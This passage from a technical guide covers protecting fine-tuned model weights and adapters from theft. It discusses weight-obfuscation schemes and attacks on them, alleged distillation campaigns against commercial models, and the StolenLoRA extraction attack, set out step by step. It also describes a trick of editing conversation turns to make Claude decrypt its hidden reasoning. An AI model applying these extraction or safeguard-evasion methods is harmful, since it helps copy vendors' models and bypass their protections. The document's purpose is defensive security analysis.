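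An owner with several authorised adapters could probably recover the original W, even though, as Ahn and colleagues point out, authorised users never receive it directly. With the keys for five adapters, an owner could assemble five different versions of W + BA, which is the input Spectral DeTuning needs. Horwitz and colleagues recovered Stable Diffusion 1.5 from five such versions.

Ahn and colleagues tested LoREnc against Spectral DeTuning, and the recovered weights stayed far from the originals even when the attacker collected many adapters. The attacker in that test didn't have the keys, so the result doesn't show that LoREnc would withstand an attacker who has assembled the authorised models.

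Secure hardware in the phone could store the keys and do the small share of the arithmetic that uses them. But if the owner could see the inputs and outputs of that calculation, they could work out the missing matrix with ordinary linear algebra after enough independent inputs. *SLIP* (2024), an earlier design that also keeps a model's strongest patterns in a secure place, addresses this problem by adding noise that later cancels out, and it describes its protocol as provably secure. The secure part can run on a remote server, but the phone then needs a network connection, and network delays slow the model down.

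### Attacks on similar schemes

Researchers have recently broken several other methods that hide weights with arithmetic that takes little compute. In *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked five of them, including NNSplitter and LoRO, which adds a low-rank mask to each weight matrix. Across ten combinations of model and task, the copies they recovered from LoRO averaged 90.6% accuracy, compared with 91.1% for an attacker who had the unprotected weights. An attacker who retrained the public base model without using the hidden weights reached only 62.5%.

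The attack works because a low-rank mask covers only a few directions and leaves the rest of each matrix exposed. LoREnc has the same property, as the two-by-two example shows. But Zhou and colleagues did not test LoREnc, and their attack assumes that the protected model comes from a public base model. If a vendor used LoREnc on such a model, an attacker could probably take the missing patterns from the public version, since fine-tuning usually changes them little. A base model that the vendor trained from scratch and never released would be harder for an attacker to repair.

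ArrowCloak, a 2025 method for hiding weights, came with an argument that breaking it was as hard as solving a well-known cryptographic problem. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) found in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* that the argument did not hold, and they recovered working models from the hidden weights and the public base model. The recovered classifiers gave the same answers as the originals on 94% to 99.5% of test inputs. A more complicated mask reduced agreement to 48% on one model but put a greater load on the phone's secure hardware.

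This history is a good reason not to rely on LoREnc for a valuable model until independent researchers have attacked it. LoREnc's own tests against retraining and Spectral DeTuning used only Stable Diffusion 1.5, and its tests on language models covered only collapse and recovery.

### Choosing a protection for a phone

Ahn and colleagues reject conventional encryption partly because the phone would have to load the whole decrypted model into memory. LoREnc needs just as much memory, since W̃ is as large as W, but it avoids decrypting a large file. But someone who steals a conventionally encrypted file without its key gets nothing to retrain. A vendor that can accept slower loading therefore gets better protection against stolen storage from conventional encryption, with the key in secure hardware.

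Neither method stops an authorised owner from reading the model in memory. The more direct solution is to run the entire model inside the phone's secure hardware. Sun and colleagues considered this impractical because more than half of the apps they studied used the GPU, which secure hardware could not easily access. But *TZ-LLM* (2025) runs language models in Arm TrustZone, the TEE on many phones, and lets them use the phone's AI processor. According to Huang and colleagues, it makes users wait 5.2% to 28.3% longer for the first token and slows the rest of the answer by 1.3% to 4.9%.

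That is a modest overhead for keeping the decrypted weights away from the phone's operating system, though a TEE can also have flaws. Support is a bigger obstacle because phones differ in their processors and software. Huang and colleagues say that no widely used system lets developers run models this way without extra work. An app maker that can't rely on a TEE should assume that a determined user will eventually copy the model, and should keep any weights that must stay secret on a server.

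## Copying a model through its answers

Keeping weights on a server stops users from copying the file, but they can still collect the model's answers and train another model to imitate them, which is called distillation. The model that supplies the answers is the teacher, and the one that learns from them is the student. The copier needs only an account that can send prompts. Encryption and key control don't prevent distillation, because the host decrypts the weights to run the model and the copier doesn't need access to them.

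The copier writes many prompts, sends them to the teacher, discards the poor answers and fine-tunes the student on the rest. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that did this in 2024. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train a Qwen model further.

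Limits on outbound data don't help either, because the answers take up little data and sending them is the service's purpose. At four bytes per token, 10,000 answers of 500 tokens each come to 20 MB.

Most distillation is legitimate. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Disputes arise when a company distils a competitor's model without permission.

### The advisory of September 2026

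On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, which accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of copying models this way. The US agencies allege that since at least late 2024 these companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and that distillation is the "critical core" of how they develop models.

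According to the agencies, the companies spread their requests over many routes, including cloud providers, services that resell access to several models, and unofficial proxies known as "transfer stations". If a vendor blocked one route, software switched to another automatically. The agencies think the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, but The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes that this assessment does not allege that the government directed them.

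The agencies' accounts of DeepSeek and Moonshot list the American models each company used and the skills it wanted, but include no logs or sample prompts. The agencies say DeepSeek collected data between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, yet DeepSeek's list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, or given loose dates. Moonshot's list is also puzzling because it includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI lets anyone download.

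Anthropic has published more about how it identified the copiers. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributes over 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic relied on network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. Some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

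Anthropic's later figures are much larger. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) cites more than 151 million exchanges linked to Alibaba from May through July 2026 and more than 12.1 million linked to DeepSeek in 14 days of July.

Outsiders can't check this evidence because only the vendors have the request records. Anthropic also competes with these companies and supports restricting their access to chips. But Lawfare notes that OpenAI and Google have reported similar campaigns, including one that sent 100,000 queries to Gemini. Large-scale distillation therefore very probably took place.

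How much distillation contributed to the Chinese models is less certain. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that the benefits are large for skills that the student model's developer has no process for training, and smaller elsewhere.

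### China's reply

China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless. A ministry spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused the United States of a double standard (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run *Global Times*).

The ministry is right about the technique, and the US agencies and Anthropic both accept this. Its reply is weaker on the conduct the agencies describe, such as the use of fraudulent accounts and of proxies that evade regional restrictions. Reuters reported that in talks in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against distillation that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitment.

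### Breaking the terms and stealing the weights

Distillation is not illegal in itself. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's restrict training competing systems without permission. A customer who ignores these terms has broken a contract, so the vendor can close the account and perhaps sue. The customer may also have broken the law by using a false identity or a stolen login. Someone who copies a weight file without authorisation has usually committed a crime, regardless of the contract.

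Press coverage often confuses distillation with network intrusion. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) says an April White House memo is about foreign groups "cracking into" American networks, but the passage Lawfare quotes from the memo is about distillation campaigns. The legal position may change. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report that recommends ways of penalizing "illicit extraction".

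A clause in a deployer's contract that requires the vendor to report stolen weights might not cover a campaign that copied the model through its answers, so the deployer should ask for notice of both.

A deployer can also copy a model without meaning to. The lender whose fine-tuned GPT-4.1 model is about to be shut down might save its answers and use them to train an open model, which is also distillation. An internal tool for summarising loan applications probably doesn't compete with OpenAI, but the lender should check the terms if it plans to train on the answers and not just use them to compare models.

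### StolenLoRA

The accused companies wanted the general abilities of the largest models. Copying one institution's adapter is a smaller job. In *StolenLoRA*, Wang, Teng and colleagues (2025) tested this on image classifiers. They trained rank-4 adapters for a public vision model, ViT-Base, on five separate tasks, such as identifying bird species, then tried to copy each adapted model with 10,000 queries.

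The attacker in these tests doesn't have the training images, but knows what the model is for and the names of its categories. The attack proceeds as follows:

1. A language model writes varied descriptions of each category, for example a particular bird in different settings and lighting.
2. A public image generator turns the descriptions into pictures.
3. The attacker trains a first copy on a few of these pictures, using the category in each description as the label. This takes no queries.
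4. The attacker generates more pictures and runs them through the copy. If the copy confidently agrees with the description, the attacker keeps that label.
5. The attacker sends the pictures the copy is least sure about to the target model, trains on its answers and repeats step 4 until the queries run out.

The table shows how often each model answered correctly. The attacker started from the same base model as the target in the third column and from a different one in the fourth.

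| Task | Target model | Copy, same base | Copy, different base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 88.1% | 73.2% | 50.1% |
| Everyday objects | 94.5% | 89.3% | 65.0% |
| Indoor scenes | 85.5% | 82.6% | 65.1% |
| Dishes | 91.1% | 80.6% | 44.5% |
| Flowers | 98.7% | 87.5% | 61.2% |

Wang and colleagues define the success rate as the copy's accuracy divided by the target's. Their best result is 96.6%, for indoor scenes. With a different base model, the highest rate was 76.1%, although the paper's abstract implies that the 96.6% holds in that case too. The measure also somewhat overstates the attack's success, because part of the copy's accuracy comes from the public base model and the generated pictures, not from the target's answers.

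An attacker who knows the base model therefore has a large advantage. A hospital that fine-tunes an open model loses some protection if it publishes that model's name. Copying an adapter for a closed model is more like copying without knowing the base, since the attacker can't download it.

These results may not carry over to language models. A classifier returns a short list of probabilities, while a model that summarises loan files writes a paragraph, which gives someone copying the model more to learn from but is also harder to reproduce accurately.

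### A defence with two adapters

Wang and colleagues propose training two adapters, A and B, for the same task and choosing one at random to answer each query. Training minimises

loss(A) + loss(B) − λ · KL(A‖B)

The first two terms keep both adapters accurate. The last term rewards differences between their output probabilities, measured by KL divergence and weighted by λ. The copier then receives inconsistent answers, which are harder to imitate.

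On the bird task, the defence cut an older attack's accuracy from 70.9% to 20.8% when the copier had the same base model. It lowered the accuracy of the attack described above by only about 10 points, to roughly 64%. Wang and colleagues call for stronger defences.

The defence would also be awkward in practice, because the deployer has to train and host two adapters, and the same input can produce different answers on different days. A hospital would struggle to explain to a surgeon why a warning disappeared when the model processed the same notes again.

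### What a copier gets and what a file thief gets

| | Copy trained on answers | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour on the tasks the copier sampled | Similar | Identical |
| Behaviour on other tasks | May differ widely | Identical |
| Base model needed | Any the copier can train | The exact one, if the thief took only an adapter |
| Information about training records | Only what the answers reveal | Weights that the thief can test offline |
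| Effect of revoking the owner's key | None on the copy | None on decrypted weights |

Wang and colleagues tested the difference in the first two rows by training a copy on the target's own training images but with a different base model. The copy's predictions were closer to the target's on images of the same kind than on unrelated pictures from the web. The weaker match on unrelated pictures may not matter to a copier who wants only the specialised skill.

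When an adapter runs on a closed model, training a copy on its answers can be more useful to an attacker than stealing the adapter file. The copy is imperfect, but it works without the vendor's base weights.

Hiding part of a model's output makes copies of it worse. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and copiers want that reasoning most. In an Anthropic test reported in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%.

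### Controls on questions and answers

The defences against this kind of copying are limiting access, monitoring queries and restricting output. A vendor that hosts the adapter operates most of them, but the deployer controls who uses its own application.

| Control | Vendor or host | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Access limits | Verifies accounts, blocks regions, caps request rates | Decides who may use its application and how often |
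| Query monitoring | Compares traffic across many customers | Compares users within its application |
| Output restrictions | Hides reasoning and blocks attempts to extract it | Removes scores and detail that users don't need |

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says early evidence suggests that new methods have cut the data copiers collect by around 90% to 99%. One defence is to encrypt Claude's reasoning, which is separate from encrypting the weights. Users could get around this by editing earlier turns of a conversation to make Claude decrypt the reasoning and print it. API accounts created after 31 August 2026 cannot make such edits with some of Anthropic's newest models, according to 许. Software also blocks attempts to extract the reasoning, and wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests.

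The 90% to 99% figure is Anthropic's own measurement, and it measures the data collected rather than the quality of the resulting copies. Anthropic acknowledges that copiers can also move to a vendor with weaker defences. It adds that blocking copiers means turning away paying customers, which gives other vendors a reason not to block them.

These systems protect the vendor's model and may not detect someone copying a deployer's adapter. Suppose the bank with the fine-tuned Nova Pro model opens its application to outside mortgage brokers, and one of them wants to copy the model. Every question reaches Amazon through the bank's invoking role, so the broker's traffic looks like the bank's, and only the bank can tell which broker asked each question.

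Monitoring total volume won't help much either. If 100 brokers each ask 100 questions a day, the application handles 10,000 questions daily, as many as Wang and colleagues used for a whole attack. With a limit of 200 questions per user per day, that attack would take one account 50 days, but ten accounts working together would need only five. The bank should therefore also look for the patterns Anthropic and the US agencies describe: new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and many similar prompts about one narrow skill. To do so, it has to store prompts, which contain customers' details and need as much protection as the training files.

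Restricting a model's output offers limited protection against copying. When Wang and colleagues' target returned only its chosen category, without probabilities, a simpler version of the attack fell from 75.4% to 67.0% on the bird task with the same base model. With a different base model, the restriction made some copies slightly better. Removing scores that users don't need is easy, but it doesn't prevent copying.

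The US agencies also recommend that vendors subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers. The Next Web objects that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing it. For a bank or a hospital, this is worse than a refusal, which staff would notice. A deployer should ask its vendor to commit in the contract to blocking suspicious requests openly and never secretly altering answers.
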